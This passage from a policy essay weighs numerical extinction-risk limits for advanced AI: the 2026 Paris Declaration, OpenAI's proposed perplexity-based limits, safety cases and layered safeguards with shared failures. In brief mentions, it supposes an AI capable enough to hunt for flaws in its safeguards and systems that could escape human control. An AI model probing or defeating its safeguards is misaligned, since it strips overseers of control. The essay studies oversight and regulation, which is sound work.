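The November 2026 Paris Call doesn't set a numerical risk limit either. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and the developers promise to be able to shut their models down. The companies also agree to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government could still set a numerical limit later. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

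Three weeks later, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on how intelligent AI may become, and to require safeguards before each step up. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower number means a more capable model.

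Perplexity has an advantage over the probability of extinction because labs can measure it. But a model with internet access can be much more dangerous than a model with the same perplexity and no internet access. Someone also has to decide which level of perplexity is too risky and what counts as an adequate safeguard. If the labs decide this among themselves, the public will have no more say than it has now.

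### When nobody can measure the risk

A 1% ceiling has no effect unless somebody can tell whether a system exceeds it. An engineer can show with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses by testing it about 3,000 times without a failure. Nobody can test an AI system's extinction risk that way. There have been few serious accidents to learn from, researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

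Koessler and colleagues add that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model can find assumptions that lower its estimate from 2% to 0.8%, and an outsider would struggle to prove the lower figure wrong. Regulators could use independent assessors, or give different assessors separate parts of the problem so that none can aim for a particular total.

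The best reply to this difficulty is that the developer should have to show that its system is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove that the risk is too high. A drug company can't sell a new medicine merely because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument failed, the developer couldn't go ahead. Ignorance about the risk would then count against the company creating it instead of the people exposed to it, and the company would have a strong reason to pay for better ways of measuring it.

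Developers could make such a case more manageable by dividing it into parts. The NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that reactor cores would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years of operation, because of hazards such as sabotage and earthquakes. So they proposed a separate limit on how often a melted core could lead to a large release of radiation. An AI developer might show that each of three safeguards fails at most once in 100 times. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is at most one in a million. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a flaw that defeats all three, that chance is about one in 1,000. AI safeguards may well share flaws, especially if a system is capable enough to look for them.

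The strength of the proof matters as much as the limit. Suppose an inspector is 95% confident that a safety case is sound, which would put the risk below 1%, but thinks the risk would be 50% if the case were wrong. The 5% chance that it is wrong adds 2.5 percentage points, which alone puts the overall risk well above a 1% limit. To meet that limit, the inspector would have to be more than 98% confident in the safety case, even if the risk were zero whenever the case was sound.

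If no developer can meet that standard, the ceiling amounts to a ban, and it makes little difference whether the number is 1% or 0.1%. Bostrom's objection is then at its strongest, because people will die of diseases during the wait for a proof that may never come. A regulator could reduce that harm by allowing research on weaker systems, which might produce the evidence, and by requiring the strongest proof only for systems that could escape human control, but it would still have to decide how long to wait.

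The public therefore needs a say in who has to prove what, as well as in how much risk is acceptable. A large majority in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted companies to demonstrate control first, which hints at what the public would choose. But the survey question left out the cures and other benefits that people would give up in the meantime, and what should happen if the demonstration took 30 years.
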